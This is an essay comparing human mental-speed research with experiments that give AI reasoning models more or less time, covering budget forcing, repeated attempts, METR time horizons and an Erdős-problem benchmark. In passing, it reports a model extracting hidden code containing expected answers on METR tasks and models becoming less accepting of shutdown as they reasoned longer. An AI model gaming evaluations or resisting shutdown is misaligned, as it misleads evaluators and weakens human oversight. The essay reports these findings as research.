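Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, analysed 172 studies with a total of 53,542 participants. Schubert gives their average correlation as −0.24, meaning that people with higher test scores tended to have shorter times. This correlation is modest, since 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect one. Speed and intelligence share about 6% of their variance. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the faster one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

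Sheppard and Vernon found that, for some measures, the link tended to strengthen as the timed tasks became more complex. Individual studies can also find a stronger link. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter and colleagues (2023) gave the Hick task and a timed reasoning test to 200 people aged 17 to 30, most of them university students. The correlation was −0.42 after adjusting for measurement error. At that level, the chance that the better reasoner in a random pair is also the faster rises to about 64%.

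Reaction time includes the time a person takes to see the signal, decide what it means and move a finger, and a cautious person may also wait for more certainty. The drift-diffusion model separates these parts, and its drift rate measures how strongly the evidence pushes a person towards the right answer. Schubert recorded the brain activity of 40 people aged 18 to 75 during three simple tasks. When the signal in the Hick task could appear in more places, people needed longer to take it in or respond, but their drift rate hardly changed. Making a letter-matching task harder lowered the drift rate, and making a memory task harder affected both the drift rate and the time needed to take in the signal or respond. Delays of the same length can therefore have different causes.

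Drift rates are also related to intelligence. In 2020, Veronika Lerche and colleagues gave 125 people 18 tasks, some of which took about 0.6 seconds and others about three. They found a strong relationship between general intelligence and what people's drift rates had in common across the tasks. Drift rates in the longer tasks helped predict intelligence even after the researchers accounted for those in the shorter tasks.

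Löffler and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, studied tasks meant to test how people control their attention and thoughts. A single factor accounted for the drift rates almost as well as a model with several factors. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) notes that this factor correlates highly with working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, and with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That paper's own drift-rate factor, from five attention and comparison tasks, correlated with every other ability measured, in both the first test and the retest.

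Whether these results concern speed depends on what drift rate means. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* equates drift rate with the ratio of signal to noise in a person's evidence, and so with the speed of information processing. But in this model, faster processing can look the same as better evidence. The studies of drift rate therefore give good support for the idea that intelligent people make simple decisions efficiently, but weaker support for the idea that their brains run faster.

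### Why a correlation does not make speed part of intelligence

Speed and good reasoning could go together in people because something else, such as brain structure, affects both. In that case, making one person think faster would not change how well they reason. Similarly, among cars on sale, a high top speed probably goes with good brakes because expensive cars tend to have both, but fitting a more powerful engine to a cheap car would not improve its brakes.

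Intelligence could also lead to faster reactions, rather than the reverse. Deary (2001) describes two kinds of explanation for the link between reaction times and intelligence. One is that faster processing connects them. The other is that the link comes from people's attention and how quickly they learn the task through practice. If so, intelligent people do well on reaction-time tasks partly because they are intelligent.

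Genetic studies don't settle whether faster processing improves reasoning. Sheppard and Vernon report that the correlation between speed and IQ is due in large part to shared genetic influences. Those genes could make neurons faster, which then improves reasoning, or they could shape some feature of the brain that affects speed and reasoning separately.

A perfect correlation between speed and intelligence among people would show only that the two always go together in human brains, which are all built in much the same way. It would not make speed part of intelligence in general, because a slower copy of a brilliant mathematician would still have all of the original's ability to reason.

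### When better reasoners take longer

The modest link between speed and intelligence comes mostly from tasks that nearly everyone can do, and it may disappear on tasks that people often get wrong. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 problems based on the Wason selection task, in which a person decides which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. People with higher general intelligence solved more of the problems, but they were neither faster nor slower.

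The link between speed and accuracy can also reverse from one task to another. In 2014, Frank Goldhammer and colleagues analysed computer tests taken by 1,020 German adults aged 16 to 65. In the reading tasks, people who took longer were less likely to be right. In the problem-solving tasks, such as organising information on a computer, people who took longer were more likely to be right, especially when the problem was hard. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* explains that practised readers recognise words and sentences more or less automatically, so slow reading is a sign of difficulty, whereas solving an unfamiliar problem takes time and deliberate work.

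*Automatic for the kids* describes several later studies that support the result for problem solving. One found the same pattern in a larger dataset from the same testing programme. Another tested 2,000 young people in Finland on complex problems. Those who scored higher on a separate reasoning measure spent more time on the problems and solved more of them. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* compares students in many countries and reports that better readers also spent slightly more time on computer-based tasks, including more time on relevant pages.

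One reason is that people stop at different points. Suppose a puzzle takes 12 steps. Someone who needs eight seconds for each step and finishes the puzzle takes 96 seconds. Someone who needs ten seconds for each step but gives up after five steps takes 50 seconds. The second person thinks more slowly but has the shorter time.

The time children spend on wrong answers fits this explanation. *Faster ≠ Smarter* found that abler children took longer than less able children to answer incorrectly, especially when a task's difficulty matched their ability. They were probably still working on a problem they had some chance of solving. The effects were small, and the children who answered slowly may have differed in patience as well as ability.

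None of this shows that a particular person would do better with more time. The able people in these studies might have been right however long they took, and the less able ones might have gained nothing from extra time. To find out, researchers have to vary how much time people have.

### A brain model in which haste causes errors

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, used data from 650 people in the Human Connectome Project, a large study of brain connections, to try to explain why better reasoners take longer on hard problems. People with higher intelligence scores took longer to solve difficult problems. The slower solvers also had higher average functional connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of their brains tended to rise and fall together.

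The researchers then built a computer model of each person's brain network. They adjusted the connections until the simulated activity matched the person's scans, and used the models to study a simulated decision circuit. When its parts were poorly synchronised, the circuit reached a conclusion before gathering much evidence. When they were better synchronised, it took longer to decide, combined the evidence better and held information in working memory more reliably.

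The model provides a possible mechanism for the correlation, in which one feature of a brain network can both slow decisions and make them more accurate. If so, slowness need not mean that anything is working badly. The simulated circuit behaves partly as if it had a high threshold for evidence, which would place slow and fast solvers at different points on the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Better working memory would also improve the quality of conclusions.

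The simulations cannot show that this mechanism makes real people intelligent. A model can match someone's scans without reproducing how they reason, and the simulated circuit makes much simpler choices than people do when they solve a puzzle. The human data are correlations, so they do not show that greater synchrony would improve a person's reasoning. Testing that would require an experiment that changes synchrony, or at least speed, and then measures the effect on reasoning.

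### Speeding people up with nicotine

Nicotine shortens people's reaction times, so researchers can use it to test whether faster processing improves reasoning. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people either a placebo or nicotine through the skin. The experiment was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was receiving which. If greater speed causes greater intelligence, nicotine should have raised intelligence scores.

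In a memory task, the participants saw a short series of digits and then decided whether another digit had been among them. The researchers measured reaction times and the delay before the P3, an electrical response in the brain that appears about a third of a second after an important signal. The participants also took an intelligence test.

Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn, in *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract about the experiment, give these results. The test statistics imply about 45 participants.

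| Measure | Effect of nicotine | p-value | Estimated share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 0.026 | 8% |
| Delay before the P3 | Shorter | 0.010 | 12% |
| Intelligence score | No significant change | 0.078 | 5% |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if nicotine had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggest that structural properties of the brain affect both.

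This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The estimated effect on intelligence scores was 5% of the variance, not much less than the 8% for reaction times. A result of 0.078 in a small sample is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. The experiment does show that a person can become measurably faster without becoming clearly more intelligent.

Nicotine may also change more than speed. The news site ScienceNordic describes a University of Copenhagen study of 24 non-smokers that measured accuracy instead of motor speed. Its findings suggested that people on nicotine answered faster but less accurately. If nicotine makes people hastier, that haste could hide any benefit of faster processing. No drug is known to speed up processing while leaving caution and attention unchanged.

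### Changing the time limit

Researchers can change how much time people have more easily than how fast they think. Borter and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons of reasoning tests with and without time limits. In 1986, Philip Vernon and Lida Kantor gave timed intelligence tests to half of their participants and untimed tests to the other half. Everyone also did reaction-time tasks. If time limits created the link between speed and intelligence, the link should have disappeared in the untimed group. It was slightly stronger there, though not significantly so.

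In 2002, Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze gave 367 people timed and untimed reasoning tests and measured their mental speed with simple clerical tasks on paper. Faster people tended to score higher on both kinds of reasoning test, but the link was stronger on the timed one. They concluded that a timed reasoning score reflects both reasoning ability and mental speed, so it exaggerates the relationship between the two.

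The two results differ partly because the studies measured speed differently. A clerical task resembles a timed test because both reward getting through many items, whereas a reaction-time task measures single responses. Both studies still found some link when there was no time limit.

Borter and colleagues statistically separated reasoning ability from the effect of running out of time, which they identified from questions left blank at the end of each part of the test. Removing this effect from the reasoning scores weakened their correlation with mental speed only slightly from −0.42. However, only the part of mental speed that showed up more strongly as the Hick task offered more choices was still related to reasoning. People who handled more choices quickly tended to reason better. Basic speed, which affected all versions of the task equally, helped people get through the test but was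 not related to reasoning.

A time limit can also change how people think. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, tested people on Raven's matrices, in which they choose the piece that completes a pattern of shapes. Some had no time limit, some had 20 minutes and others had less. Almost everyone could finish within 20 minutes at their normal pace, and the average person in that group finished with half the time left. Even so, the 20-minute group worked faster from the first question and got fewer right than people without a limit.

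Haste explains only part of the drop in accuracy under a time limit. Among answers that took the same time, those from people with a limit were less often right. These people were also less likely to work out the missing piece before looking at the options. A deadline can therefore lower accuracy even for people who don't need the extra time, and a tester who announces a ten-minute limit may get a different result from one who records answers after ten minutes without announcing a limit.

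Gonthier also found that, without a time limit, more able people slowed down more on the hardest questions. This difference tended to disappear under high time pressure. Yet more able people were more accurate under every limit, by roughly the same margin. Timed tests may therefore still rank people in much the same order, even when they change how people work.

### Is mental speed the basis of intelligence?

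The psychologist Hans Eysenck divided performance on intelligence tests into speed, persistence and error checking, and treated mental speed as central. *The Measurement of Intelligence* (Eysenck, 1973), a collection with the same title as the 1926 book, includes his own chapter on the subject and another on individual differences in speed, accuracy and persistence. Persistence matters because someone who thinks quickly but gives up early will still fail at hard problems.

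Arthur Jensen proposed a mechanism by which even a small difference in speed could change how hard a problem someone can solve. People can hold only a little information in mind at once, and it fades within seconds unless they refresh it. Suppose a problem takes eight steps, and the result of the first step fades after ten seconds. Someone who takes one second per step finishes in eight seconds and still remembers that result. Someone who takes one and a half seconds per step needs twelve seconds and has forgotten it by then. More time doesn't help the slower person, because the information fades again on every attempt.

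This argument explains how very simple tasks could predict performance on difficult ones, but it depends on speed relative to forgetting. If the slower person's whole mind ran twice as fast, the eight steps would take six seconds and the first result would fade after five, so they would still fail. The benefit Jensen describes therefore requires thinking to speed up while forgetting does not, which amounts to a better memory. A person could get much the same benefit by writing the first result down.

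Critics object that a correlation of −0.24 is far too small for speed to be the basis of intelligence, and Schubert agrees that it doesn't justify such a claim. She also complains that researchers often treat any reaction time as a measure of mental speed without defining mental speed. Defenders can reply that a single reaction-time task is a poor measure, since it also reflects eyesight, movement and caution. In the title of a manuscript included in her thesis, Schubert, Dirk Hagemann and Gidon Frischkorn call general intelligence "little more than the speed of higher-order processing". They found that, in 122 people, the timing of relatively late brain responses to a signal explained about 80% of the differences in general intelligence.

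That correlation is remarkably high, but it comes from one fairly small sample and doesn't establish cause. Three of the researchers behind the nicotine experiment had also written this manuscript, and the experiment led them to doubt that speed was the cause. The late brain responses could come sooner in intelligent people because earlier stages of processing pass on better information.

Other critics explain intelligence mainly by working memory. *Which working memory functions predict intelligence* (2008) argues that working memory builds up relationships between ideas by temporarily linking their parts, and that people who can hold more of these links can solve more complex problems. Both this theory and Jensen's predict that people will fail when a problem has too many parts to hold in mind at once, but Jensen's attributes the failure to working too slowly and this one to holding too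 few links. An experiment could test which explanation is right by presenting a problem more slowly while preventing people from forgetting its earlier parts. If slower people then caught up, speed would have been the obstacle.

Supporters of Eysenck and Jensen can fairly reply to the nicotine experiment that speed may matter mostly during childhood, when a mind that processes a little more each day could build up knowledge and better methods over many years. Giving an adult a dose of nicotine can't reproduce that. This reply makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can speed up a child's brain for ten years. It also changes the theory, since speed would then help someone become intelligent, but their intelligence would consist of the knowledge and methods they had acquired.

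The evidence supports a limited version of the mental-speed theory. People who make simple choices quickly tend to reason better, and time limits don't explain the whole relationship. But good reasoners often take longer on hard problems, and the attempt to make people faster did not clearly make them more intelligent.

### A narrow range of speeds

Human speeds vary very little compared with those in the thought experiments. Borter and colleagues treated single responses faster than 100 milliseconds or slower than 1,100 milliseconds as outliers, which made up less than 0.21% of responses in each version of the task. People's average times varied much less than single responses. In the version with four possible places, they capped the averages at 600 milliseconds, which affected only three of the 200 people.

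We can therefore learn almost nothing from these data about a thousandfold speed-up. Suppose people take 350 milliseconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 40, and people who are one standard deviation faster score six IQ points higher on average. If this relationship is linear, even a mind with a reaction time of zero would score only about 50 points above average, because zero is fewer than nine standard deviations from the mean. But if every 11% reduction in reaction time adds about six points, a thousandfold speed-up would add about 360. The two predictions are nearly the same within the range of human speeds, so no ordinary sample of people could show which is right. Neither figure would mean much anyway, because IQ ranks people against one another, and nobody has scored 360 points above average.

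The studies are more useful for understanding measurement, since any system that can give up early may look fast only because it gave up on the hard questions. Some findings may apply only to people. For instance, anxiety or test-taking habits may explain why people work worse under a generous deadline, and another kind of mind might not react to a deadline at all unless someone told it about it.

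## Experiments on AI systems given more or less time

Human reaction times differ too little to show what a large speed-up would do. An experimenter can raise a language model's token budget 64-fold by changing one setting, as Guedes de Souza and Panisson did. The same model can also attempt a question thousands of times without remembering earlier attempts.

### A longer chain or more attempts

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes two ways to give such a model more time. In sequential scaling, each step builds on earlier ones, usually because the model writes a longer chain of reasoning. In parallel scaling, the model makes several independent attempts and a rule combines them, for example by taking the answer that most attempts reached.

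Four attempts of 2,000 tokens use roughly as much computation as one chain of 8,000, but they can run side by side and finish in about a quarter of the time. The advantage of the long chain is that its last 2,000 tokens can use a result from the first 2,000.

A model can also finish an answer, read it and then write another. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this from lengthening a single chain of thought.

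### What longer reasoning adds

The most direct experiments use a method called budget forcing to override the model's stopping rule. The experimenter can end the reasoning early by inserting the marker that normally closes it, which makes the model give its best current answer. The experimenter can also prolong the reasoning by blocking that marker, and may add the word "Wait" to encourage the model to check its work. In *Continually self-improving AI*, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, and the trend continued to some extent when the researchers blocked the marker two, four or six times.

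Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in 2025 and reported that it raised a model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%. The competition had only 30 problems, so the model solved about two more.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then falls as the model starts repeating itself. Shorter answers are also more accurate on average than longer ones, and long chains of reasoning grow mainly because the model keeps revising its work. Cutting these chains short wouldn't necessarily make them right, because a model that finds the solution at once writes little, while one that has made a mistake may write a great deal trying to recover.

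Longer reasoning helps least with questions that depend on remembered facts, such as a person's birthday, because a model can't work these out the way it can work out the product of two numbers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that the gains on such questions flatten and sometimes turn into losses. Some models made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, but largely because they abstained more often. Others began attempting questions they had previously left unanswered, and many of the new answers were made up.

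Board-game programs had already shown how much extra search can improve play. In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead for five seconds per move. Its neural network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. On that scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how far training could replace search in the board game Hex. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much computation for search during play to reach the same strength. This is a quality gain if we count only the computation used during play.

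### More attempts, and a way to choose between them

With enough attempts, a model may produce a right answer to almost every question, but a user needs to know which answer is right. In one experiment from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, a model tried to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests checked its solutions. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each.

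The same researchers had a small model attempt competition mathematics problems. It produced at least one right answer on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and on 98.4% with 10,000. When the researchers used majority vote or a separate scoring model to choose one answer per problem, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so a hundred times more computation added less than one percentage point to the accuracy a user would get. The 98.4% figure may also overstate the model's ability, because some of the right answers among 10,000 attempts could be lucky guesses at a number.

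Majority voting can make an unreliable model more or less accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's attempts are independent. A majority of 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. In the same way, waiting longer made an error more likely in the evidence model when the drift pointed towards the wrong answer.

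*Chronos* (2026) identifies combining parallel attempts as a key bottleneck and tries to reduce it by estimating the quality of each attempt from signals produced during the reasoning. These estimates can help, but they are weaker evidence than a passed software test or a checked proof.

Giving every question the same number of attempts also wastes computation, a problem that *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) examines. Suppose a tester allows 64 attempts for each of 100 questions, but 80 of the questions need only four each. Then 4,800 of the 6,400 attempts, or 75%, are unnecessary, and a better stopping rule would avoid them without changing any answers.

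People often learn from a failed attempt, but *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that no earlier work shows that off-the-shelf models do better by reading their previous answer than by starting again. Models that can see their previous answers often repeat them. Starting again at least gives the model another chance to take a different approach.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

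In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they reason for longer. One type of question said that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were, which was always two.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one experiment, they asked for different amounts of thought and set a token budget. In the other, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

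With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right about the fruit. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distracting statements and no set reasoning budget, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

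Familiar wording could also mislead the models. In one question, the researchers described a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and tried to solve that instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because the distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

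In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. The extra reasoning had led it towards plausible-sounding explanations, which the examples let it check against known grades.

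A model may write more because it is already confused, so comparing short and long answers to the same question does not establish that length caused the errors. Experiments with set reasoning budgets are better evidence, and their results were more mixed. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose with moderate reasoning, then fell and recovered as reasoning increased further. Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests when models reasoned for longer. They had designed their new tasks to provoke failures, so the results show that longer thinking can reduce accuracy, but not how often.

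More reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no correct answer. The researchers asked models how they felt about being switched off. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

### Thinking instead of acting

An agent that works with software can often run a program instead of predicting what it will do. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) define overthinking as an agent's tendency to rely on its own reasoning when it could get information from its surroundings. They analysed 4,018 attempts to fix software bugs. Agents with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs, and reasoning models had overthinking scores almost three times as high as other models.

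Despite this correlation, more reasoning sometimes helps. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the faults at its high reasoning setting and 21.0% at its low one. When the researchers ran the low setting twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, the result rose to 27.3%, most of the way to the high setting's. The two runs cost about $800, 43% less than the high setting.

A model can also abandon a promising idea too soon, which Yue Wang and colleagues called underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025). They judged that more than 70% of the wrong answers they examined contained at least one correct line of thought. Making the model less likely to write words that signal a change of approach improved its accuracy without retraining. A larger token budget alone might not have solved the problem, because the model could think for a long time in total while spending very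 little of it on each idea.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks. A player moves the stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of N disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 disks need 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles at increasing sizes. The models' success at Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Their reasoning at first grew longer with the size of the puzzle, but it got shorter when the puzzle became too hard, even though the models had tokens left. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

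One objection was that the models were running out of room to write down all the moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first mistake came much too early for that, at about move 40 with 8 disks and within about the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with 10 disks.

Early mistakes could also be careless slips. Suppose a model uses the correct method but slips on 1% of moves. Its first slip would come after about 100 moves on average, however many disks there are, and it would complete all 255 moves for 8 disks only about 8% of the time. Reducing the slip rate to 0.1% would raise that to about 77%, but the model would still almost never complete 32,767 moves, and a person with pencil and paper might fail in the same way.

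*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several of the leading models at the time to write a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The models were right in a very high share of cases and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* describes this test as preliminary. The test shows that the models could express the method, but Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise, so they may have learned the program in training rather than working it out.

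The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty. The correct move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a much shorter puzzle may require searching through many possibilities. This could explain why a model can make 100 correct moves in one puzzle and fail within a few moves in another.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) supports each side on a different point. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks when the researchers let them solve it in stages, so output length was not the only problem. But some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original experiment had no solution, so failing to solve them did not show a lack of ability. When the researchers used only solvable ones, the models succeeded on very large versions.

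### Which failures have lasted

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well count the fruit correctly. The tendency to repeat answers seems more persistent. Several papers had noticed it in particular settings, but *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, from September 2026, argues that it is a common failure across methods that ask a model to build on its previous answers. Jiang and colleagues found in 2026 that failing to finish also remains common.

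### Do models and people slow down on the same problems?

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared people and models on seven kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic and visual-pattern puzzles. They recorded how long people took to respond and how many tokens the models wrote before answering. The models tended to write more tokens on problems that took people longer, both within each kind of task and across kinds.

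The match suggests that the number of tokens at least partly reflects how demanding a problem is, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for thinking steps. The match does not show that models and people take the same steps, because two very different processes can both take longer on harder problems.

The match also doesn't show which of two thinkers is more intelligent, because it comes from comparing easy problems with hard ones, not one person or model with another. The studies of people showed that an able person may spend longer on a problem than a less able one, because the less able person gives up.

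In some cases, token counts measure how hard a question is for a model but not how hard it is for anyone else. The models tested by Gema and colleagues wrote much more about counting two fruits when the question included irrelevant statements, though most people would still find it trivial.

### Slowing a model while the game continues

In most of these experiments, the problem stays the same while the model works on it. One small, informal experiment instead added delays to a language model's replies while it played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides build and fight at the same time. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, normally took about six seconds to reply and played against the game's weakest built-in opponent. The experimenter ran ten games at each speed.

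| Time per reply, compared with normal | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1× | 10 |
| 2× | 10 |
| 3× | 9 |
| 4× | 7 |
| 5× | 2 |
| 6× | 0 |

The first delays did little harm, partly because the game kept carrying out orders the model had already given. After that, the model's results fell quickly. Against a harder opponent, the model won about half its matches when the game paused for each reply and none when it didn't.

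In one game the model had a large pile of unspent resources and an army made up entirely of workers, which casts doubt on the experimenter's view that its decisions stayed good throughout. A critic also pointed out that a slow player needs a different strategy, such as building defences that work without orders, and that nobody had trained this model to play slowly. Russell and Subramanian's slower machine likewise needed a different program. The experiment shows that delay can ruin a player's results, but it doesn't show how well a good slow player could do.

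### Agents and experts with the same number of hours

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

As with the hypothetical systems F and S, whether the agents or the experts did better depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from additional hours.

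The 32-hour result is the best of several separate attempts, so it shows what a small group of experts could produce without working together, not what one person could produce in 32 hours. The agents' longer totals also combined separate attempts.

The RE-Bench agents are now old, and newer tests use harder tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In November, METR released results for some tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

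These weaknesses fit the results on repeated attempts. A computer can check a program thousands of times, and developers can use those checks in training, but nobody has an automatic test of whether a research idea is promising. The results do not show whether the models would have done better with more time.

### Human task time and model thinking time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, by how long a task takes a human expert. People often mistake it for how long an AI agent can work. METR records the experts' times, measures how often an agent succeeds at each task, and fits a curve relating success rate to expert time. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take experts two hours, the agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

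METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. This is largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Agents therefore keep some of their advantage when we count steps instead of clock time.

To count as long in METR's sense, a task must also be hard to split into parts that can be done separately. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them at once. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide when each repair exposes another fault.

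A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. For GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average would be 50%. Repeated attempts with a reliable checker would raise that to about 67%, but would be very unlikely to raise it to 100%.

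In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warned at the time that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few suitable tasks, so the figure is best treated as a lower limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November and concluded that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

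Cheating makes time horizons less reliable, because an agent that finds the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

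OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives less impressive figures for everyday research. It estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. If the trend between the two groups of tasks extends to shorter ones, the agents would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a little over two hours.

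In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He is right that success on tidy test tasks may not carry over to messy work, but the two sets of figures also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and they take longer than an employee who already knows the project. A job that takes that employee two hours might take METR's contractor a whole day, so some of the difference between the figures may come from the people rather than the agents.

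### Open problems with a fixed budget

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, turns 68 of them into a test for AI systems. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on his website in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

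Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results for five models, which each made one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in about 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget without producing a verified proof.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, then let GPT-6 Astra make more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent software. The model solved three more problems.

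| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run, so roughly 11 times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut them all off. For these problems, the budget for each attempt seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of attempts. But Epoch AI changed the budget, the agent software and the number of attempts together, so the effects of budget and number of attempts can't be fully separated.

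GPT-6 Astra failed on the other 63 problems, most of which it attempted between two and five times. These failures are weak evidence that it could never solve them. If it had a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

Requiring proofs in Lean adds work that mathematicians don't normally do. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, but translating it into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could find the right idea and run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean. But because a computer checks the proof, nobody has to judge whether a confident answer is correct or choose between rival answers from extra attempts.

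Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. This total is not directly comparable with the two problems solved in Epoch AI's original run, because it includes work by different systems and was not reached under a common budget. In September, Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results. Nobody can tell how much of an improvement came from better reasoning and how much from a longer search without knowing how much time and computation were used.

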